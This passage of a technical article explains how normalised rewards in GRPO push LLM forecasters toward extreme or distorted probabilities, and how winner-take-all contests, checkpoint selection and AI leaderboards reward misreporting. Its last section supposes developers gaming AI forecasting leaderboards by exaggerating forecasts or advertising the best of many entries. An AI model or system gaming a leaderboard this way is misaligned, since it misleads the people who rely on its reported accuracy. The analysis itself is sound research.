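where S is the reward and μ₁ and μ₀ are its averages for the two outcomes. The averages do not depend on q. The divisors change the weights on the two outcomes from p and 1 − p to p/σ₁ and (1 − p)/σ₀. Training therefore pushes towards the report that would be honest for a forecaster with a different belief:

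(p/σ₁) / (p/σ₁ + (1 − p)/σ₀).

In the example, the Brier rewards have σ₁ = 0.025 and σ₀ = 0.075. The weights are 28 and 4, so the algorithm pushes forecasts towards 28/32 = 0.875, which is higher than any forecast in the group. If the forecasts then gather around 0.875, the target moves to about 0.94, and after that to 0.97.

Training can start in the right direction. When a model's forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 1, σ₁ and σ₀ are equal and the division does no harm, so the forecasts first gather near the true probability. As they do, σ₁ and σ₀ become unequal, and training starts to push the forecasts towards the extreme.

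### Whether other proper scores escape

In an appendix, Bereket and Leskovec repeat the advantage calculation with the Brier score and find the same bias. They conjecture that the bias affects strictly proper scores more generally, but do not prove it.

A short argument supports the conjecture for yes/no events when the score is smooth and the forecasts are close together. Suppose the forecasts cluster around c. A forecaster who believes c expects the highest reward from reporting c, so raising the report slightly does not change the expected reward. The gain in reward if the event happens, multiplied by c, must therefore equal the loss if it does not, multiplied by 1 − c. The spread of rewards under each outcome is proportional to that gain or loss, so σ₀/σ₁ = c/(1 − c), whichever proper score the developer chose.

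Substituting this into the formula shows that the odds of the target equal the odds of the event multiplied by the odds of c. If p is above one half, the event's odds are greater than 1, so the target is always above the current forecasts. If p is below one half, the target is always below them, and it matches them only when p is exactly one half. The division has in effect turned the proper score into the absolute error, under which the best report is also 0 or 1.

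With three or more outcomes, the distortion can sharpen a forecast, flatten it or move probability between outcomes. *AlphaBet* shows that the division multiplies each outcome's probability by roughly 1/σ for that outcome, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the true chances of A, B and C are 60%, 30% and 10%. The model's forecasts centre on those values but vary by about 6 points for A and B and only half a point for C. Under the log score, the three standard deviations (σ) are about 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05. The target becomes 63%, 16% and 21%, so C's probability roughly doubles because the model's forecasts for it vary so little.

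### Evidence from forecasting real events

Turtel and colleagues noticed the problem some months before Bereket and Leskovec explained it. They rewarded their 14-billion-parameter forecaster with the Brier score. With the division, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without it, the share was 7.9%. Extreme forecasts are right for some real events, but the model gave a probability of 1 even while writing that it might be missing something.

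Without the division, some responses switched between English and Chinese or broke into gibberish. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for such text and trained on 100,000 more questions. Training with this version of GRPO lowered the model's ECE from 0.089 to 0.054 and its Brier loss from 0.215 to 0.192.

*AlphaBet* repeated the comparison in 2026 with GLM-4.5-Air, a much larger model. Its Brier loss sums the squared errors over all possible outcomes. After training with the log score, the loss was 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it. The untrained model scored 0.731, so training with the division made the forecasts worse. The difference came mainly from calibration, and there was no significant difference in how often the model's favoured outcome was right. Training with the Brier score gave similar results.

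In one set of experiments, the models settled on 50% for every question instead of moving to extreme forecasts. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, kept the division and trained the models on questions whose outcomes were known. Levy attributes the result to the noise in single outcomes. The rule above predicts no push if the models treated every question as a coin flip, but it does not explain why they would learn to do that. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets not removing the division and says that keeping it weakens these results.

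Levy had more success using market prices as the target instead of outcomes, which also avoids the bias. If the market price is 70%, each forecast always gets the same reward, so the division rescales the rewards without favouring one outcome over another. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way matched market prices more closely than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, made a similar change for American football. They replaced the result of each game with the share of past games that teams had won from a similar position. They also prevented the reward from changing the model's written reasoning, because they found that training corrupted it. Their 7-billion-parameter model became as well calibrated as the betting market. But such repairs need a good probability estimate before training starts. Bereket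 and Leskovec point out that one may not exist, and that relying on one limits the model's chance to learn something more precise.

### Confidence in answers and thresholds for abstaining

The bias is strongest when every response in a group shares the same random outcome. When a model states confidence in its own answers, a group often contains both right and wrong ones. The algorithm then divides all their rewards by the same number, so the division does not treat them differently within that group. But if the model gives the same answer every time, the whole group is right or wrong together, and the bias returns.

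Developers of confidence training have begun to leave out the division. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), which uses a Brier reward, leaves it out because dividing can turn small differences in reward into extreme updates, citing Bereket and Leskovec. *Sample What You Say* (2026), which trains models to give answers in the proportions they state, also subtracts only the average. Neither choice by itself shows how much the change helped.

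*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* shows that the division can stop the confidence threshold from affecting when a model should abstain. Each prompt gives a threshold, and the penalty for a wrong answer rises with it, from 1 at 50% to 9 at 90%. But if a group contains one answer and one abstention, the answer gets +1 after the division if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, at either threshold. The model therefore gains on average by answering whenever its chance of being right is above one half, even when the threshold is 90%.

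Only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserve some information about the size of the penalty, and such groups were rare in training. This explains why an earlier method that used the division produced nearly the same abstention rate at every threshold. Without the division, Qwen3-4B abstained on about 19% of questions at a threshold of 10% and 49% at a threshold of 90%. The accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 90% threshold.

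Removing the division was not enough to stabilize training. The penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1, so a few wrong answers can dominate an update. The researchers gradually rescaled all the rewards at each threshold by a factor that ended at 1 − t, which leaves the best decision unchanged.

### When the grader makes mistakes

An algorithm that maximizes the average reward can still teach a model the wrong probability if the grader is unreliable. Suppose a grader rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones. An answer with a 90% chance of being right has a 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73% chance of being marked right. Under a strictly proper reward, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting 0.73 for that answer, and 0.24 for an answer with a 20% chance of being right. The model learns to predict the grader's marks, and more training only makes those predictions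 more precise.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates the two error rates from a small set of answers whose correctness is known, then uses them to correct right-or-wrong rewards. On a set of programming problems, the correction raised one small model's accuracy from 9.0% to 10.5% and another's from 8.6% to 8.7%.

The same approach could repair a Brier reward. With the error rates above, the scorer would replace each mark y with (y − 0.1)/0.7, which averages 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. The scorer would first need to write the Brier loss as q² − 2qy + y, so that errors in individual marks cancel on average. Using one pair of error rates for every subject would still leave a bias if the grader were stricter in some subjects than in others.

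## Forecasting contests and model selection where only the top score wins

A strictly proper score encourages honesty among forecasters who want the best average score, but contest entrants usually want a high rank. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives several examples. The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, named its top 2% "superforecasters". Netflix offered $1 million to the team that best predicted how users would rate films. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, ranks entries on a leaderboard that recruiters use to find staff. Such contests appeal to organizers because one large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and costs less to administer.

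Suppose ten people forecast one event, and the lowest Brier loss wins, with ties settled by a random draw. All ten believe the event has a 60% chance. If they all report 60%, each has a one-in-ten chance of winning. The table shows what happens if one of them changes their report while the other nine stay honest.

| Report | Expected Brier loss | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.2400 | 10% |
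| 0.61 | 0.2401 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.4000 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.2500 | 40% |

Any report above 0.6 wins outright if the event happens. An entrant who claims certainty therefore wins six times as often as an honest one, even though their expected loss is much worse. A report of 0.61 would win just as often, unless a rival reported something higher, such as 0.62.

This race ends when six entrants report 1 and four report 0. The ten reports still average 0.6, but the winning report is always 0 or 1. Each entrant has a 10% chance of winning, and nobody gains by switching. An entrant who moved from 1 to 0 would share a 40% chance with four others and win 8% of the time. An entrant who went back to 0.6 would never win, because someone else would always have reported the exact outcome.

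### Two forecasters who want to beat each other

Lichtendahl and Winkler studied a milder version of this incentive in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007). In their model, two forecasters report probabilities for one event, and each cares about both a proper score and a bonus for beating the other. They examined the best response to an honest rival and the equilibrium when both forecasters compete. A competitive forecaster typically reports a probability closer to 0 or 1 than the one they believe.

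A simplified case shows how the bonus changes the best report. Suppose a forecaster with belief p states q, and the rival is equally likely to state any probability from 0 to 1, whatever the outcome. If the event happens, the forecaster wins when the rival's report is below q, which has probability q. If it doesn't happen, the forecaster wins with probability 1 − q. The overall chance of winning is

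pq + (1 − p)(1 − q),

which is 1 minus the expected absolute error. Competing for rank alone has turned the Brier score into the improper score from the first section, under which the best report is 0 or 1.

If the forecaster gives the Brier reward and a one-point bonus equal weight, the best report for a belief p is 2p − 0.5, as long as that lies between 0 and 1. For a belief of 0.6, the best report is 0.7. If the bonus has four times the weight of the Brier reward, the best report for the same belief is 1.

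Lichtendahl and Winkler point out that this can make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident, and that a reader who knows the incentive can correct for it. In the equal-weight case, the reader would convert a report of 0.7 back to a belief of 0.6. But every belief from 0.75 upwards leads to a report of 1, so the reader could not tell a belief of 0.75 from one of 0.99.

Exaggeration can even help an organizer who only wants the average of the forecasts. *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* analyses contests in which forecasters guess a quantity using both private information and information they all share. A plain average of honest forecasts gives the shared information too much weight, because it enters every forecast. Competitors exaggerate their private information, which counteracts this and makes the average more accurate than it would be if they were honest. Witkowski and colleagues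 reply that better methods of combining forecasts consistently beat simple averaging and can make use of honest reports.

### More events, more rivals and linked outcomes

A long contest doesn't make honesty the best strategy when rivals all submit the same forecasts, though organizers often hope it will. If nine entrants state 0.6 for each of 100 independent events, the tenth can copy them on 99 events and state 0.61 for the last one. Everyone scores the same on the 99 events, so the tenth entrant wins if the last event happens, which is again 60% of the time. In a real contest, rivals' forecasts differ, and such a small change would rarely decide the result.

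*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that a long contest can give the best forecaster a reason to report probabilities closer to 50% than they believe. Suppose one entrant is right to be 80% sure which way each of ten independent events will go, while the rivals know nothing and state 50% for each. If the informed entrant honestly states 80%, they need at least seven events to go the expected way to win, and the chance of that is 88%. If they state 65%, they need only six, and the chance rises to 97%. Their expected Brier loss worsens from 0.16 to 0.18, but it is still lower than the rivals' 0.25.

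Monroe and colleagues compare this to a sports team that slows the game down when it is ahead. A team that is behind takes long shots, and a weak forecaster can similarly gain by exaggerating, because a more variable score is more likely to overtake the leader's. They prove that the leader's incentive to moderate persists however many events there are, though the benefit can become tiny. In one of their cases, with 32 events and a belief of 90%, the leader does better to state 70%, but if the rivals state 50%, an honest leader already wins about 99.9% of the time.

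They also find that two contestants will stay roughly honest if each thinks they could win and is sufficiently unsure about the other's forecasts and the outcomes. In a long contest, one of them may stop believing they could win, because differences in skill become clearer as the scores add up.

Adding rivals strengthens the incentive to report extreme probabilities. *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studies contests in which all entrants have the same beliefs. If there are enough entrants, each one reports 0 or 1 for every event in every equilibrium without random choices. The number of entrants who report each combination of outcomes is roughly proportional to its probability. If entrants choose at random instead, each in effect draws one combination from the shared belief and reports it as certain. The winner is whoever drew the combination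 that occurred, so the winning entry reveals little about the probabilities.

"Enough" means more entrants than 1 divided by the probability of the least likely combination. That is more than eight entrants for three fair coins and more than nine quintillion for 63 evenly matched basketball games, so the theorem doesn't imply that real tournament entries will consist entirely of zeros and ones.

The theorem allows for correlated outcomes, which can make a long contest behave like a short one. If ten events depend on the same election, so that either all happen or none do, they amount to a single event. Against rivals who state 0.6, an entrant who states 1 for all ten wins 60% of the time, just as in the one-event contest.

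### How a statistician won Kaggle's basketball contest

Each March, Kaggle invites people to forecast the US college basketball tournament. In the early years, entrants gave a probability for each of the 2,278 possible pairings of 68 teams, and Kaggle scored them by their average log loss over the 63 games of the main bracket. Log loss is the log score with its sign reversed, so it is strictly proper, but only the top few entrants won prizes.

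Arfa (2015), whose team came 79th out of 341, advised future entrants to "gamble more" by manually adjusting their predictions for a few games. According to Arfa, most of the teams at the top and most of those at the bottom had done this. The winning team's loss was 0.439, compared with 0.480 for Arfa's team and a median of 0.489.

Those figures show why a gamble could be attractive. Suppose a team raises its forecast for one game from 60% to 99%. If the favourite wins, the team's average loss improves by 0.008, nearly the gap between Arfa's team and the median. If the favourite loses, the average worsens by 0.059, enough to drop Arfa's team well below the median. Five successful gambles would have brought Arfa's team roughly level with the winner. If each favourite had a 60% chance, all five would succeed about 8% of the time. These gambles make the team's expected score much worse, but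 they are reasonable if the team cares only about finishing first.

Andrew Landgraf, a statistician at the research organization Battelle, took a more systematic approach and won in 2017, as Ohio State University's *Andrew Landgraf (Statistics PhD '15) Wins 1st Place Prize* (2017) confirms. Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket* reports more than 440 competitors and prizes for the top five. The blog post *wisdom of week 20* (2017) excerpts a Kaggle interview in which Landgraf described his method.

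Landgraf built one model of the games and another, based on entries from 2015, of what rivals were likely to submit. He then simulated the tournament and the rival entries 10,000 times, producing a leaderboard each time. He tried a general-purpose optimizer, but it was slow and gave poor results. Instead, he repeatedly drew pairs of entries from the range of probabilities that were plausible under his game model. He kept the pair that most often put him in the top five, because he was aiming for any prize rather than first place specifically.

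Landgraf estimated that submitting his model's average probabilities would have given him a 15% chance of a top-five finish, and that the optimized pair of entries had a 25% chance. Some of that gain may have come from having two entries, since the 15% appears to describe one. By his figures, forecasting skill mattered more than strategy. His chance would have been about 1% if all 440 or so competitors had been equally likely to win a prize, so his model of the games raised it to 15%.

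Landgraf acknowledged that luck plays a large part in such contests. He entered again in 2018, when only the top three won prizes, and estimated his chance of winning one at about 4%.

The contest has since switched to the Brier score and grown to 3,485 entries, according to *Fail Better, Then Finish 21st* (LaRock, 2026). The switch makes extreme gambles less risky, because the Brier score penalizes false certainty less harshly than log loss does.

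### Choosing the winner by lottery

No contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule can make honesty the only best strategy in every situation. Witkowski and colleagues prove this by noting that a fixed rule has finitely many possible results, while an entrant can choose from infinitely many probabilities, so some reports must lead to the same result as others.

They solve the problem by drawing the winner at random, with better forecasts getting better odds. For one event and n entrants, let R be a strictly proper reward between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus the Brier loss. Entrant i wins with probability

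1/n + (1/n) × (R for entrant i − average R of the other entrants).

These probabilities are never negative and always add up to 1. An entrant cannot change the others' average, so they can improve their odds only by raising their own expected R, which they do by reporting honestly. The formula adapts a payment rule that compares each forecaster with the average of the others, from Kilgour and Gerchak's *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*.

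In the ten-person example, an honest entrant has a 10% chance of winning. Claiming certainty lowers the entrant's expected R from 0.76 to 0.60 and the chance of winning to 8.4%. Dividing each entrant's R by the total would also give probabilities that add up to 1, but it would reward dishonesty because the divisor depends on the outcome, as it does in a skill score with a same-sample base rate.

When a contest covers several events, the organizer averages each entrant's chances of winning across the events and holds one draw. Witkowski and colleagues call this the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism, or ELF. It rewards honesty even when events are correlated, and the most accurate forecaster always has the best chance of winning. But with n entrants, nobody's chance can exceed 2/n, however many events there are. In a contest with 100 entrants, a perfect forecaster would lose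 at least 98% of the time.

Their other mechanism, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to the entrant who wins the most lotteries. If events are independent, the best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100% as the number of events grows. Honesty is optimal only if entrants also believe that the outcome of one event gives them no information about another. Basketball doesn't meet this condition because, as Arfa noted, a low-ranked team that wins its first two games has probably been underrated, so forecasters should raise their estimate of its chances in the next one.

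I-ELF also needs far more events than a basketball tournament provides. If a perfect forecaster competes against 99 people who are certain of the wrong result in all 63 games, the perfect forecaster has a 2% chance of winning each game's lottery and wins 1.3 of them on average. Each rival has a chance of just under 1% per lottery, but with 99 of them, at least one wins three or more lotteries about nine times in ten.

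Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, calculated how many events are enough to find a good forecaster. They also studied an approximate alternative, called multiplicative weights, which chooses each entrant with probability proportional to

exp(η × total reward),

where η is a small positive number. A small η keeps the influence of any one event small, so the chance of winning rises almost in a straight line with the reward for that event. The best report is then close to the honest one.

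The table applies their formulas to 100 entrants. The aim is a 95% chance of choosing someone whose expected Brier loss is within 0.1 of the best entrant's.

| Rule | Best report | Number of independent events that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total wins | May be far from the belief | 1,520, if everyone is honest anyway |
| Multiplicative weights | Within 0.01 of the belief | 166,000 |
| I-ELF | The belief itself | 444,000 |

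These are worst-case guarantees, and a real contest might need fewer events. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues emphasize that the number of events required depends in the same way on the number of entrants and the desired accuracy for both multiplicative weights and an honest highest-total contest. In this example, however, constant factors mean that multiplicative weights needs more than 100 times as many events for its guarantee. With the η used in the table, an entrant who led last place by 63 points, the largest possible lead in a 63-game contest, would be only 1.17 times as likely to win as the last-place entrant, so the contest would be honest but would choose its winner almost at random.

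ELF cannot use the log score, because that score's losses have no limit and would produce negative probabilities. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no honest contest can always favour the forecaster with the better expected log score. So Kaggle could not have repaired its original contest just by adding a lottery.

An organizer can avoid lotteries by paying every forecaster according to a proper score. Lichtendahl and Winkler propose strictly proper joint scoring rules, which are based on sharing business between forecasters and are meant to encourage cooperation. Both solutions give up the single guaranteed prize for the top score, which attracts many entrants.

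### The luckiest checkpoint

A developer who keeps the best-scoring of many checkpoints is also running a contest with one winner. Selection can favour checkpoints whose errors happened to raise their scores on the test questions, even though the checkpoints have no strategy.

Suppose a developer tests 21 checkpoints on independent yes/no questions, each with a 60% chance of "yes". One checkpoint always states 60%. The other 20 state 50% or 70% at random on each question, so their reports are right on average but vary for no reason. The steady checkpoint has an expected Brier loss of 0.24, and each of the others has 0.25.

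| Questions in the test | Chance that a noisy checkpoint comes first | Average loss of the best noisy checkpoint on the test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96% | 0.232 |
| 200 | 78% | 0.237 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.244 |

These figures use a normal approximation. With 100 questions, a single noisy checkpoint has only about a 15% chance of beating the steady one, but the developer tests 20 of them. The winner appears to have improved the loss from 0.24 to 0.232, but its expected loss on new questions is 0.25, so the developer has chosen a worse model while believing it is better.

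The Brier score is strictly proper, and on average it ranks the checkpoints correctly. But noise in a checkpoint's forecasts worsens its expected score while making its measured score more variable, and selecting only the top score from many checkpoints rewards that variability. Flu teams that tuned their models by cross-validation faced a different problem, because the contest's improper score favoured false certainty even with unlimited data.

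More questions help, and the number required grows slowly with the number of checkpoints. Under the formula that Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues give for honest entrants, going from 100 candidates to 10,000 requires only about 1.6 times as many questions for the same guarantee. Detecting a difference in skill half as large requires four times as many. Late in training, when checkpoints differ very little, a test that easily separated earlier checkpoints may mostly measure luck.

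Testing the chosen checkpoint on fresh questions gives an unbiased estimate of its loss, but it doesn't show whether a rejected checkpoint was better. A developer can instead retest several leading checkpoints or average their forecasts. In the example, averaging all 20 noisy checkpoints would remove most of the random variation and lower the expected loss to about 0.2405, nearly as low as the steady checkpoint's.

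### Leaderboards for AI forecasters

Public leaderboards combine the problems of contests and checkpoint selection. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, names three main benchmarks that keep adding new questions: ForecastBench, Prophet Arena and a series of tournaments for AI systems run by the forecasting platform Metaculus.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a regularly updated set of 1,000 automatically generated questions about future events. Forecasters submit their answers before the outcomes are known, so the outcomes cannot be in a model's training data. To compare models with people, the team collected forecasts from experts and the general public on a random subset of 200 questions.

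The number of questions matters when scores are close. In the checkpoint example, the steady model's true advantage of 0.01 is 1.4 times the standard error on 200 questions and 3.2 times on 1,000, so a gap that is fairly reliable on the full set could easily be luck on the subset. Related questions increase the uncertainty. If the 1,000 questions were 200 groups of five, and the questions within each group always had the same answer, they would carry no more information than 200 independent questions.

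*AIA Forecaster* criticizes all three benchmarks for including questions with little relevance to practical forecasting. For example, ForecastBench includes questions about the ratings of professional chess players, and the Metaculus series includes questions about podcast rankings. A system could rank higher by doing well on such questions without being better at forecasting wars or economic policy. A proper score cannot correct for this, because it only evaluates forecasts on the questions chosen.

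Luck affects comparisons between groups less than it affects which system comes first. Metaculus titled its report on the first quarter of 2025 "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots" (cited in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, 2026). That result is weak evidence about today's AI systems because it covers those from early 2025.

A developer that gains publicity only from first place has the same incentive to misreport as Landgraf, even if the leaderboard uses a strictly proper score. If it can see the standings before a tournament ends, it might exaggerate its forecasts when behind and moderate them when ahead. If it enters 20 versions of a system and advertises the best, it does publicly what the checkpoint example describes. Human entrants did the gaming documented in the basketball contests, and a high-ranking AI system is not necessarily gaming anything.

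Benchmarks that keep adding questions let an organizer check whether a top score came from luck. The organizer can freeze the leading systems and compare them again using only questions written after the original ranking. A system that led through luck will tend to fall back, while a better one should keep its advantage. This works only if the organizer reports the new scores for all the frozen systems, because announcing only the new winner would start another contest for the top score.
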